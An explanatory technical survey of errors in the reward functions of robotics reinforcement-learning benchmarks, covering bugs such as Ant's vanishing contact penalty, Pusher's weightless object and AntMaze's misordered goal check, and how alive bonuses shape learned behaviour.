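# Errors in the Hand-Written Reward Functions of Robotics Benchmarks

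## How a benchmark reward is written and where its errors are recorded

Robotics benchmarks are public collections of simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk or an arm open a drawer, that researchers use to compare reinforcement learning algorithms. These algorithms learn by trial and error, guided by a reward function, which is a short piece of code shipped with the benchmark that gives the simulated robot a numerical score after each step. The algorithm is designed to maximize the total score, and papers often rank algorithms by the total they reach. The ranking is meaningful only if the code rewards the benchmark's stated task, and developers and users have found many cases in which it did not.

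### One reward function, step by step

Walker2d is a flat, two-legged figure with seven rigid parts and six hinges, and its task is to walk to the right. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, it receives an action, which is six torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses (17 numbers for its height, angles and velocities) into an action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters.

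The documentation page Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, from the nonprofit that maintains the task, gives the reward as an alive bonus plus forward velocity minus a control cost. With the default weights of 1, 1 and 0.001, the reward for step *t* is

$$r_t = 1 + \frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{0.008} - 0.001\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

Here *x* is the robot's horizontal position in metres and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of the six squared torques. The alive bonus (`healthy_reward` in the code) is a fixed amount added to the reward at each step on which the robot has not fallen.

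A walker moving at a steady 1 m/s covers 8 millimetres per step. At each step it earns 1 for being upright and 1 for its speed, and it loses at most 0.006 for effort (the control cost), which happens when all six motors run at full torque. An episode of 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, therefore has a return (the sum of its rewards) of at least 1,994. The control cost is so small that, in practice, Walker2d rewards staying upright and moving fast. The reward for speed has no upper limit. At 4 m/s the return is about 5,000, and no return counts as completing the task.

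Learning algorithms rarely maximise the plain sum. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, write the usual objective for a policy π as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The algorithm maximises the average, over many episodes, of a sum in which the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and in Walker2d 100 steps is less than a second. Papers report the undiscounted return, so readers compare a somewhat different quantity from the one the algorithm maximises, even when the reward function has no fault.

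### How an episode ends

A Walker2d episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination depends on the robot's state. The simulator treats the robot as fallen and ends the episode if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres or the torso tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees). If the robot is still up after 1,000 steps, the episode reaches its time limit and is truncated.

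The distinction between a fall and a timeout matters because most algorithms learn by estimating how much reward is still to come. The correct estimate is zero after a fall, but after a timeout the algorithm should include the reward it expects the robot would have earned by continuing. With γ = 0.99, a walker moving at 1 m/s and earning about 2 per step has a discounted future reward of about 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. An algorithm that treats the timeout as a fall values the last step at about 2.

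*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) illustrates the point with a race. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, a driver may cross it heading for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If crossing it only truncates the episode, the driver has reason to keep the car under control.

For years the standard software reported both kinds of episode ending through a single flag called `done`. A second field gave the cause, but many users never read it. When the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a standard learning algorithm) in July 2022, only one handled the difference correctly. Some benchmarks avoid termination. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) gives almost all its tasks fixed episodes of 1,000 steps and no terminal states.

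### Dense rewards, sparse rewards and success tests

Walker2d's reward is dense, meaning that nearly every action changes it a little. The Control Suite's running cheetah also has a dense reward, which is its forward speed divided by 10 m/s and clipped to between 0 and 1. A sparse reward stays at zero until the robot achieves the goal. The suite's pendulum task has a sparse reward, which is 1 when the pole is within 30 degrees of vertical and 0 otherwise.

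Sparse rewards are harder to get wrong but also harder to learn from, since an untrained policy that never reaches the goal by chance receives no information. Designers therefore add shaping, which rewards partial progress. Meta-World's original reward for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere had terms for reaching toward the object, then grasping it, then moving it to the goal. A policy can collect each added term without finishing the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems in which language models write reward code, also reports that rewards that are easy to optimise tend to drift from the designer's intent, while faithful ones can be too sparse to train on.

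A benchmark can train policies on a dense reward and score them with a separate measure. Meta-World trains on shaped rewards, but its benchmark score is the mean success rate, which comes from a yes-or-no success test in separate code. The reward and the test can therefore be wrong independently of each other. In Walker2d and related tasks, the return commonly serves as both training signal and score, so an error in the reward also affects the published score. For its own comparison, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* replaced the return on those tasks with a physical quantity such as the distance covered.

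### The benchmarks and their versions

Most of the recorded errors come from a few benchmarks, all of which run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch.

Walker2d is one of eleven robot tasks in Gymnasium, the maintained successor to *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), where the set began. The others include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar tasks but uses a uniform reward scale. Each step in its benchmarking tasks earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the return of a 1,000-step episode falls between 0 and 1,000. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a single Sawyer arm, and researchers use it to test whether one policy can learn many skills.

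Gymnasium-Robotics, a companion collection to Gymnasium, includes the Fetch tasks and AntMaze. In the Fetch tasks, an arm reaches for a target or pushes, slides or lifts an object to one. In AntMaze, the four-legged Ant navigates to a goal. HumanoidBench, by Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), has 12 locomotion and 15 manipulation tasks for a model of the Unitree H1 humanoid with two dexterous hands. Assistax, by Leonard Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), has five assistive care tasks, such as feeding a person or scratching an itch.

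Gym and Gymnasium task names include a version number, as in Walker2d-v4. The Farama Foundation traces the version history back to 2016.

| Version | First release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | gym 0.0.1, 2016 | Original tasks |
| v1 | gym 0.1.0 | Corrections to configuration errors; robot episodes of 1,000 steps |
| v2 | gym 0.9.5, 2018 | New link to the simulator (mujoco-py 1.50 or later) |
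| v3 | gym 0.12.0, 2018 | Options for changing reward weights and, slightly, the robot |
| v4 | gym 0.24, 2022 | Move to DeepMind's own MuJoCo module; loss of some v3 options |
| v5 | gymnasium 1.0.0, October 2024 | Fixes to several reward terms; support for other robot models |

According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, the v2 and v3 environments moved to Gymnasium-Robotics in June 2025, and no release up to April 2026 adds a v6. The robot models date from around 2012 and have barely changed.

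A version number shows that a task changed, but not how. Between v4 and v5, the Walker2d developers corrected the alive bonus and also raised the friction of the right foot from 0.9 to 1.9 to match the left. If an algorithm's return differs between the two versions, a reader cannot tell from the version number which change was responsible. A paper that reports a return on "Walker2d" without a version number could be referring to any of six tasks.

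### What counts as a specification error

A specification error is any mismatch between what a benchmark rewards and its stated task. The recorded cases fall into three kinds.

- A coding error is a failure of the code to compute the designer's own formula. Until v5, Walker2d paid the alive bonus on every step, including steps on which the robot counted as fallen.
- A design error is a formula that the code computes correctly but that pays for the wrong thing. On HumanoidBench's walking task, a scripted policy that rocks in place can earn a reward comparable to that of high-scoring trained policies.
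- An undocumented change is a change to a reward function that users were not told about. Meta-World's developers replaced its original rewards with new ones, and later papers compared results across the two as if they were the same.

The last of these fits the definition less well, because the new reward may suit the task better than the old one did. The problem is that one name then refers to two different tasks. To prevent this, Brockman and colleagues guaranteed from Gym's start that any change to an environment would come with a higher version number, because results from before and after the change would not be comparable. Towers and colleagues keep this rule as a convention in Gymnasium. The Control Suite's developers instead froze their tasks, which keeps results comparable but leaves any flaws in place. *dm_control* (2020), which documents the suite's later software, describes the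 tasks as "not meant to be modified".

Design errors are harder to identify, because "the task the benchmark says it sets" is often only a few words long. The Farama Foundation's overview page, *MuJoCo*, describes Hopper's goal only as hopping and HalfCheetah's only as running. HumanoidBench describes its walking task in a full sentence, as keeping forward velocity close to 1 m/s without falling. A scripted policy that rocks in place scores well but plainly fails this task. A second scripted policy, which hops along facing backwards, also scores well and arguably fits the description, although the task is named "walk". Tassa and colleagues accept running backwards or sideways as a solution to their humanoid task, arguing that the variety helps exploration. The same behaviour can therefore be an exploit on one benchmark (high reward without the stated task) and a legitimate solution on another.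 When the task description is this brief, calling something a design error requires a judgement about what the designer meant.

These reward errors must be distinguished from a learner's failure. Sferrazza and colleagues ran four well-known algorithms on HumanoidBench for about 48 hours each, and all four scored below the success threshold on most tasks. PPO did so badly at walking that its curve is invisible on their plot. A low return from a robot on the floor is not evidence of a reward error, because the reward may be sound but hard to optimise. A high return with the task undone is a sign of a reward error, though training could in principle still be the cause. The scripted policies are useful evidence because they were not trained, so their high reward can only come from the reward function. Treating a timeout as a fall, as in the tutorials above, is also an error in the learner, not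 in the benchmark's reward.

A bad reward function can also go unnoticed because no algorithm has optimized it well enough to show which behavior earns the highest reward. Tassa and colleagues wrote that it is "surprisingly easy" to create tasks that agents solve by unintended strategies, and they ran a variety of learning agents on every task to find such cases. This check could find only the strategies that the agents of 2018 were able to learn.

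### Where the record lies

Changelogs are the most precise source. A typical entry gives the fault, the fix and the version. For example, the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for Gymnasium-Robotics state that, under one setting, AntMaze calculated its reward after moving the goal, and that version 4, of September 2023, reverses the order. Other entries are terse. In another release of the same library, the entry for a many-legged variant of Ant reads "Now uses the same reward function as Gymnasium/Ant", so the reader has to find the old function in the code.

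Issue threads, where users report problems to developers, record errors earlier and in rougher form. In the GitHub thread *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a user noticed that the contact forces in Ant and Humanoid were zero with version 2.0 of the MuJoCo simulator, so the reward depended on which version of the simulator a researcher had installed. The user asked whether this was intentional. The task's version number did not identify the difference, because Ant-v3 had the same name under either simulator version.

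Papers that rerun old experiments are the main source on Meta-World, whose rewards were rewritten. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) mentions the rewrite in an appendix, with links to the issue thread and the code change, to explain why its baseline results differ from the original ones. A reader comparing headline numbers would be unlikely to look there. McLean and colleagues later ran the same algorithms under both sets of rewards and measured the difference.

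Human ratings of behaviour are the newest source, and they reveal design errors that no changelog lists. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated how fully each had done its task. Their ratings followed the benchmark score closely on Meta-World (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only loosely on HumanoidBench (0.26). This evidence is limited because there were only two raters, both of whom worked on the study, and disagreement does not always mean the reward is wrong. The correlation was also low on Assistax (0.36), but there the raters gave the robots more credit than the benchmark did, partly because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool touched the patient.

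None of these sources gives an error rate. Several reward bugs in the Gym tasks lasted until the 2024 release, even though the tasks have appeared in at least hundreds of papers and their code is open, so thousands of people could have noticed them. Assistax dates from 2025 and has had far fewer users, so a short list of known faults there is weak evidence that its rewards are sound. Coding errors are also more likely to be recorded than design errors, because a developer can fix a coding error in a line and log it, while code with a design error can work exactly as its designer intended.

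Some of the evidence has been lost. Gymnasium no longer includes v0 and v1 of its robot tasks. McLean and colleagues could not reproduce the published Meta-World results of PCGrad, a method for learning several tasks at once, and suspect the original experiments used an early version of the benchmark that is no longer available.

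## Reward terms that computed the wrong quantity

Coding errors are the easiest specification errors to prove, because anyone can compare the designer's formula with the code. Most of the recorded errors are in Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks and the mazes built on them. The best documented is a penalty in Ant and Humanoid that fell to zero with a new version of the physics engine, although the reward formula had not changed.

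### How Ant lost its contact penalty

Ant has eight motors and, like Walker2d, has to move to the right. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page gives the reward for each step of 0.05 seconds as

$$r_t = 1 + \frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{0.05} - 0.5\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2 - 0.0005\,\lVert F_t\rVert^2$$

The first three terms are the same as Walker2d's, except that the control cost is weighted much more heavily. The last term, a contact cost, is supposed to penalise the robot when the forces on its body are too large. *F* lists those forces, each clipped to between −1 and 1. The simulator outputs six numbers (three for force, three for torque) for each of 14 bodies, so *F* has 84 entries. In versions 2 and 3 of the task, the policy also received these 84 numbers as input, along with 27 for the robot's position and velocity.

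Gym's code took the forces from a MuJoCo field called `cfrc_ext`. Before version 2.0, MuJoCo filled in this field at every step. From 2.0 on, the function that computes it ran only if the robot model contained force sensors or the user called the function directly. Neither was true of Ant. All 84 values the code read were therefore zero, so the penalty it computed by squaring them and multiplying by 0.0005 was also zero.

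The user who opened the GitHub thread in June 2019 found the problem by running Ant with random actions and printing the combined size of the last 84 observation values. It was zero at every step, even though the robot was touching the ground. A second user found the relevant line in MuJoCo's changelog and suggested either adding force sensors to the robot model or calling the function from Gym. Christopher Hesse, a maintainer, preferred to keep the robot tasks on the older simulator, saying "they don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway".

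Other users asked what this meant for papers that had already used MuJoCo 2.0. One answered that two algorithms run on the same setup could still be compared, but that comparing their scores with scores from the older simulator was pointless. Daniel Takeshi described a worse case, in which one paper shows that algorithm X is the best under the old simulator and a later paper shows that Y beats X under the new one, even though X would beat Y if both were run under the old one. He thought this might be unavoidable.

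Staying on the old simulator avoided the fault, but by 2022 Gym's instructions told users to install MuJoCo 2.1. JamesKCS (2022), who was using that version, reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that every contact force was zero over 10 million random steps. JamesKCS objected that the maintainers should not have closed the earlier reports when the official instructions still led to the fault. The same complaint had come up in another thread, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, where a user pointed out that the forces were part of the reward as well as the observations.

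### An experiment with two reward functions

Version 4 of the tasks, released in 2022, could read the contact forces correctly, but its developers left them out of Ant by default. According to the notes for Gym's *0.24.0* release, v4 would have the same training curves as v3, and turning on the contact forces in Ant produced "significantly worse performance".

In v4, turning on a single switch, `use_contact_forces`, added the 84 contact-force numbers to the observations and subtracted the contact cost from the reward. The developers' experiment compared the return on Ant with the switch on and with it off, so the two arms differed in both observations and reward. Even a policy that behaved identically in both arms would have had a lower return with the switch on, because of the contact cost.

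Kallinteris Andreas, a contributor, pointed this out in an issue on Gymnasium's tracker. Lightrun's *`MuJoCo.Ant` contact forces being off by default* (2022) is a copy of that issue. Rodrigo de Lazcano, who had made the v4 tasks, agreed on December 15, 2022. He wrote that the team had missed the effect of the contact cost on the return, and that its original justification, that the forces in the observations reduced performance, was wrong. He planned to run a corrected experiment that weekend. Another maintainer proposed explaining the difference in the documentation to avoid needing a version 5.

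Version 5 of Ant, released in October 2024, always includes the contact cost. It replaces the single switch with two settings, one for the observations and one for the weight of the penalty, so researchers can change each separately. If different simulator versions are counted separately, "Ant" has referred to at least five setups.

| Version and simulator | Numbers the policy senses | Contact cost |
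|---|---|---|
| v2 or v3, MuJoCo before 2.0 | 111, including 84 contact forces | Applied |
| v2 or v3, MuJoCo 2.0 or later | 111, of which 84 are always zero | Always zero |
| v4, default settings | 27 | Left out |
| v4, `use_contact_forces=True` | 111, including 84 contact forces | Applied |
| v5, default settings | 105, including 78 contact forces | Applied |

### Did the penalty or the observations matter more?

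Because the entries are clipped, the missing penalty has a maximum size. If all 84 entries were at their limit of 1 or −1, the penalty would be 84 × 0.0005 = 0.042 per step, or 42 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Six of the entries belong to the fixed world and are always zero (v5 removed them from the observations), which lowers the maximum to 39. When JamesKCS went back to MuJoCo 1.5 and ran a million random steps, only 54 of the 84 entries were ever nonzero. The maximum for those 54 is 27 per episode, and an actual robot's penalty would be smaller, since reaching 27 would require all 54 to be at the limit on every step.

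These are small amounts. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a score of 3,942 on Ant-v4 for TD3, a widely used learning algorithm, and 42 is about 1% of that. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) lists a mean score of 1,115 ± 155 for PPO on Ant-v5, so the entire penalty would be smaller than the uncertainty. The penalty is also unlikely to change what the robot learns, because Ant's control cost can reach 4 per step, about a hundred times the largest contact cost.

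The penalty is a poor measure of hard impacts even when it works. Ant weighs 911 grams, so it presses on the ground with a force of about 9 newtons, or a little over 2 on each foot if it stands evenly on all four. Because the penalty clips forces at 1, the vertical force on each foot is already at the limit when the robot stands still, and a hard landing adds little to the penalty. The penalty therefore depends more on how many body parts are in contact than on how hard they hit.

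A policy that receives 84 constant zeros in its observations loses any information about which feet are on the ground, and some evidence suggests that this matters for Ant in particular. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested similar robots in PyBullet, a different simulator, where the default observations include whether each foot is touching the ground. Removing this information lowered the final reward for Ant, which has six contact points there, but not for Hopper, Walker2d or HalfCheetah. These were yes-or-no signals, though, and the paper warns that contact forces could give a different result.

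In the Gym developers' experiment, by contrast, Ant did worse when it sensed the forces. The experiment was flawed, but the flaw may be too small to explain the result. The penalty could have directly lowered the return by at most 42. If "significantly worse" meant a loss of several hundred points, most of the loss must have had another cause, probably the 84 extra inputs. The original explanation could then have been right, even though the experiment could not establish it. In both experiments, the observations probably mattered more than the penalty. Determining whether sensing the forces helps or hurts Ant requires a comparison in which the reward stays the same.

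### Humanoid's version of the fault

Humanoid reads its contact forces from the same field, so MuJoCo 2.0 removed its penalty too. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page still lists a contact cost in the reward, with a note that it is always 0 in v4 because of a bug. Version 5 restored the cost with the settings from v3.

The possible loss is harder to calculate for Humanoid, which does not clip each force. It multiplies the sum of the squared forces by 0.0000005 and applies a cap of 10, but the documentation is inconsistent about where the cap applies. The formula applies it before the weight, which would make the penalty negligible, at most 0.005 over an entire episode. The table of settings applies it to the weighted penalty, which would allow up to 10 per step, twice the alive bonus of 5. The second reading is more plausible. On that reading, a hard landing that puts 1,000 newtons on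 one foot reduces the reward by 0.5, so the Humanoid penalty may have mattered more than Ant's.

People who rely on the documented formula can still misstate the v4 reward. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published more than a year after v5, trains on Humanoid-v4 but mistakenly includes a contact penalty in its printed reward formula. The mistake does not change the paper's results, because every algorithm ran on the same code. But a reader who implemented the printed formula would train on a different task.

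### Pusher and the distance from one step ago

In Pusher, a robot arm with seven joints has to push a cylinder to a goal position. An episode always lasts 100 steps. The reward on the Farama Foundation's *Pusher* page has a distance part and a control cost. The distance part can be written as

$$d(s) = \lVert \text{object} - \text{goal}\rVert + 0.5\,\lVert \text{fingertip} - \text{object}\rVert$$

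where *s* is the state of the simulation. (The page describes the second distance in words as fingertip to object, but its formula has the fingertip and the target.) At each step the policy picks an action *a*, the physics engine moves everything forward from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁, and the task should pay for the result. Until v5, the code measured the distances first and ran the physics afterwards:

$$\text{intended: } r_t = -d(s_{t+1}) - 0.1\lVert a_t\rVert^2 \qquad \text{coded: } r_t = -d(s_t) - 0.1\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

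The policy thus paid for the effort of an action immediately but received credit for its effect one step later. Over a full episode almost everything cancels. The intended return adds up the distances in states 1 to 100, and the coded return adds up those in states 0 to 99, so

$$R_{\text{coded}} - R_{\text{intended}} = d(s_{100}) - d(s_0)$$

If *d* starts at 0.7 and a good push brings it down to 0.1, the coded return is 0.6 lower than the intended one. With an average *d* of 0.3 over the episode, the distance part of the return is about −30, so the error is 2%. The error always lowers the return of a policy that makes progress, because the code counts the larger starting distance and leaves out the smaller final one.

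The last action affects only the effort penalty, not the distance term, so the return is highest if the arm applies no torque on step 100. A learner that handles truncation correctly will mostly avoid this, because the future reward it adds at the time limit includes the distance after the last action. A learner that treats the time limit as a true ending gets no signal that the final push was useful. For earlier actions, the delay only adds one extra factor of γ, which reduces the credit for each action's effect by about 1% at γ = 0.99. This is why algorithms could still learn Pusher well with the faulty code.

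### An object lighter than air

Another fault in Pusher was the object's density. The pull request *Fix for the collision problem in the pusher environment* quotes the original model file, which sets it to 0.00001. MuJoCo models normally use kilograms and metres, so the object was less than a hundred-thousandth as dense as air, which is about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. The object is a cylinder 10 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres tall with a sphere inside it, and together they weighed about 13 micrograms.

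The object's density caused no visible trouble until MuJoCo 3.0.0, when the arm began to pass through the object. In the thread *Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4*, a user traced the change by running a trained policy under successive simulator versions and watching the videos. MuJoCo's developers did not consider it a simulator bug, which left the robot model as the cause. Finding a better density took several attempts. At 0.01 the arm still passed through the object occasionally, and at 0.001 the object moved very slowly. The user then tried 0.5, and participants discussed retraining a policy to validate the new model. In the released v5, the object is denser than air.

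A training run would not necessarily reveal this fault. If the arm cannot touch the object, the distance from the object to the goal never changes. The object starts more than 0.17 metres from the goal, so this distance lowers the return by at least 17 points per episode. But the policy can still improve by moving its fingertip toward the object, which the shaping term rewards, and by using less torque. The learning curve would therefore look normal, rising and then levelling off.

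The maintainers disagreed about whether to correct the object in version 5 or wait for a version 6. Version 5 was already available in an alpha release, and one maintainer argued for waiting because researchers might be using it. Another replied that people have to install an alpha version deliberately. They settled on changing version 5 because the bug was so serious. They also decided to block the old task under the new simulator. Gymnasium's Pusher-v4 now raises an error with MuJoCo 3, according to *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many simulations in parallel.

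### AntMaze moved the goal before checking it

With the setting `continuing_task=True`, an AntMaze episode goes on after the ant reaches the goal, and the task places a new goal somewhere else. The code did these things in the wrong order:

1. The physics engine moved the ant, which reached the goal.
2. The task saw that the ant had arrived and moved the goal.
3. The task compared the ant's position with the new goal, found it too far away and paid nothing.

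In AntMaze, the ant could never be at the goal when the task calculated the reward. The Farama Foundation notes that the reward was zero for the full episode whether or not the ant reached the goal. Every policy therefore had the same return, so learning algorithms could not use it to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Pusher also had an error in the order of operations, but that error only delayed the reward information by one step.

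This version of AntMaze came out on January 9, 2023, and was corrected on September 18, a little over eight months later. A return of exactly zero is conspicuous, but an untrained ant can also get zero in a correct maze with a sparse reward, because it may take a very long time to reach the goal by chance. Someone who saw the return stay at zero could easily have blamed the algorithm.

The same release fixed a related error in the choice of starting positions. The task was supposed to check that the ant did not start too near the goal, but the check left out the factor that scales the maze to its full size. An episode could therefore start with the ant already close enough to the goal to end it. The developers also added a setting that leaves the goal in place after the ant reaches it and keeps giving reward while the ant stays there. With this setting, the return measures how long the ant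 spends at the goal instead of how many goals it reaches. The release notes document this option, so it is not an error, but two AntMaze scores are comparable only if both papers used the same setting.

### HumanoidStandup divides a height by a time

HumanoidStandup starts with the humanoid lying on the ground. Its goal is to stand up and stay standing. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* page gives the main reward term, which the code calls `uph_cost` even though it is a reward, as

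$$\frac{z_{t+1} - 0}{dt}$$

Here *z* is the height of the torso and *dt* is a time step. Upward speed would be the current height minus the previous height, divided by *dt*. This formula subtracts zero instead, so the result is the height multiplied by a large constant. It looks as though someone took the forward speed term from a running task and replaced the starting position with 0.

The page gives *dt* as 0.05 seconds, but published scores rule this out. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging*, the best mean return on HumanoidStandup-v5 is 161,199, or about 161 per step. A constant bonus accounts for 1 of this and the penalties are small, so the height term must be about 160. If *dt* were 0.05, the torso would be 8 metres above the ground on average. The *Humanoid* page gives the time between actions as 0.015 seconds, which implies 2.4 metres, still impossible for a robot whose torso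 is at 1.4 metres when it stands. The physics engine's own time step of 0.003 seconds gives 0.48 metres. The code must therefore divide by the length of a single physics step, although each action lasts five steps.

By the same arithmetic, a robot that stood at 1.4 metres for the whole episode would earn 1.4 / 0.003 = 467 per step, or about 467,000 in total. The robot that scored 161,199 therefore either crouched for the whole episode or stood for no more than about a third of it. PPO's score of 130,309 in the same comparison corresponds to an average height of 0.39 metres. Both robots mostly were not standing, even though their returns are far higher than the few thousand points that are usual on Ant or Walker2d.

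Paying for height is nevertheless the right choice for this task. Suppose the term had been a true upward speed. The sum over an episode would then be

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{z_{t+1}-z_t}{dt} = \frac{z_T - z_0}{dt}$$

because all the heights in between cancel. A robot that lay still and sat up at the last moment would earn as much as one that had risen to the same height at the start and stayed there. Paying for height at every step rewards the robot for getting up early and staying up, which is the stated task. The documentation also states plainly that the term is absolute and does not measure progress since the last step. The term is therefore badly named and badly scaled, but it is not a coding error. The error is in the documentation, which gives a time step about 17 times too long.

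The scale also makes the control cost, which is meant to discourage wasted effort, negligible in practice. At full torque on all 17 motors, this cost is 0.27 per step, and the robot gains that much reward by raising its torso less than a millimetre.

### Walker2d's feet and the labels on the reward

Until v5, Walker2d's right foot had friction of 0.9 and its left foot had friction of 1.9. This error was in the robot model, not the reward function, but it still affected which gaits got the most reward. Walker2d gets most of its reward by moving forward, and friction limits how hard a foot can push backwards before it slips. A robot with one slippery foot may do best with a limp, and researchers who saw a limp in their videos would have had reason to blame the algorithm.

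Several other v5 fixes concern the `info` output, extra values that the simulation returns alongside the reward. Learning algorithms normally ignore it, but people use it to check what a robot is being rewarded for. In Ant, the entry for the control cost sometimes contained the contact cost. Since the contact cost is at most 0.042 and the control cost can reach 4, a reader would have concluded that the robot was using almost no effort. In Pusher, the entry for the control cost left out the weight of 0.1, so it was ten times too large.

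The position entries for Ant and Humanoid were also slightly out of date, because the code read a body position that MuJoCo had not yet recalculated after the last physics step. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, found the same kind of stale reading in Reacher, a two-jointed arm whose fingertip must touch a target. The policy receives the current joint angles together with a fingertip position from slightly earlier in the calculation. They detected the error because the angles and the position did not agree geometrically, and one extra call to MuJoCo removed the disagreement. The error occurs in both the v4 and v5 versions of the task, but at about six billionths it is too small to affect scores.

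### Why the faults lasted

None of these errors stopped a program from running, and except in AntMaze, the reward generally went up as the robot improved. People found the errors by printing the observations, reading the code or watching videos of the arm passing through the object.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested how well learning tolerates a reward error by training a policy to swing up Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, with a shaping reward based on the pendulum's energy, which they calculated with the wrong mass. Their measure of learning speed (higher is better) was −147.8 without shaping and −91.3 with the correct mass. With mass errors of 10%, 30% and 100% it stayed between −90.8 and −88.6, and even an error of 300% gave −100.5, still much better than no shaping. They concluded that a training run is a poor way to detect the kind of error it tolerates. A healthy learning curve is therefore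 weak evidence that the code is correct. The result applies less directly to faults like a missing penalty, because they used a form of shaping that in theory leaves the best policy unchanged.

Slow discovery explains only part of the delay. Users reported Ant's missing forces in June 2019, but the default task did not include the contact cost again until October 2024. The maintainers knew about the problem throughout, but they held off because of the versioning rule, as correcting the reward would have made new scores incomparable with older ones. For the same reason, one maintainer hoped in 2022 that a note in the documentation would be enough, and another wanted to leave Pusher's weightless object unchanged until version 6. AntMaze was corrected in eight months, under its own new version number. It had few older scores to preserve because nobody could earn any reward with the broken setting.

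## Bonuses for staying upright and rules for ending an episode

An untrained robot falls within a fraction of a second, and simulating the rest of the episode would mostly produce data about a robot lying on the floor. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid therefore end the episode at a fall and add an alive bonus for each step before it. Together the two rules make survival a goal in itself, because a robot that falls loses the bonus for all the remaining steps. The Farama Foundation describes Humanoid's task as walking forward "as fast as possible without falling over", which doesn't specify how much risk of a fall is acceptable for more speed. The bonus and the termination rule set that tradeoff implicitly.

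### What a standing humanoid earns

By default, Humanoid-v5 pays 5 per step for staying up and 1.25 for each metre per second of forward speed *v*. Without the much smaller control and contact costs, the reward per step is

$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v$$

The bonus is therefore worth as much as running at 4 m/s. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds, or 15 seconds. The table compares three simple policies. The last column uses a discount factor of 0.99.

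| Policy | Steps | Distance | Return | Return without bonus | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1,000 | 0 m | 5,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Runs at 5 m/s, then falls | 400 | 30 m | 4,500 | 2,500 | 1,105 |
| Walks at 1 m/s | 1,000 | 15 m | 6,250 | 1,250 | 625 |

The runner covers twice the walker's distance but has the lowest return, which is defensible because the task forbids falling. The robot that stands still gets 80% of the walker's return without attempting the task, which is harder to defend.

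The bonus also shrinks the relative differences in score between robots that can walk. Suppose two algorithms score 5,500 and 6,500, and neither robot ever falls. The second score is 18% higher, but the second robot moves three times as fast (1.2 m/s compared with 0.4 m/s).

An optimiser will usually learn to stay upright first. The humanoid's torso starts at 1.4 metres and the episode ends when it drops below 1.0, a fall that takes about 19 steps even without resistance. A robot that lasts 20 steps earns a reward of about 100. Lasting another 20 steps adds 100 more, while moving forward at 0.5 m/s during the first 20 adds only 12.5.

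Once the robot can stand for the full episode, the same arithmetic discourages it from walking. An attempt to walk at 1 m/s has to last 800 steps to match the 5,000 points for standing still, and early attempts usually end in a fall much sooner. Standing is then a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the return even though a much better policy exists.

Discounting weakens this trap. At the start of the episode, the runner's discounted return is more than twice that of the robot standing still, because a fall 400 steps away hardly counts. Standing is worth more than continuing to run only during the last 58 steps, or about 0.9 seconds, before the fall. The trap is not weakened for an algorithm that compares the undiscounted returns of whole episodes.

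### What counts as a fall

The bonus depends on a hand-written test of whether the robot is "healthy", and the test differs from task to task. Humanoid's test checks only that the torso's height is between 1.0 and 2.0 metres. Hopper's test also limits the torso's lean to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, a copy of the Ant task in another learning library, checks only that the torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high and that the simulation's numbers are finite. Ant's test doesn't include orientation, so an Ant on its back still earns the bonus if its torso is within that range.

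Version 5 of the tasks accepts other robot models but does not adjust the height limits to fit them. The Farama Foundation's announcement of the release uses limits of 0.275 and 0.5 metres for OP3, a small humanoid. With the default limits of 1.0 and 2.0, OP3 would count as fallen from the start and every episode would last one step. Limits that are too loose are harder to notice. The announcement uses limits of 0.48 and 0.68 metres for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. With Ant's default limits, ANYmal could sink to half its normal height and still collect the bonus.

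### A bonus for the step on which the robot fell

Until version 5, the robot received the alive bonus even for the step on which it fell. In Hopper-v3, which the Farama Foundation now maintains, the code pays the bonus under this condition:

`is_healthy or terminate_when_unhealthy`

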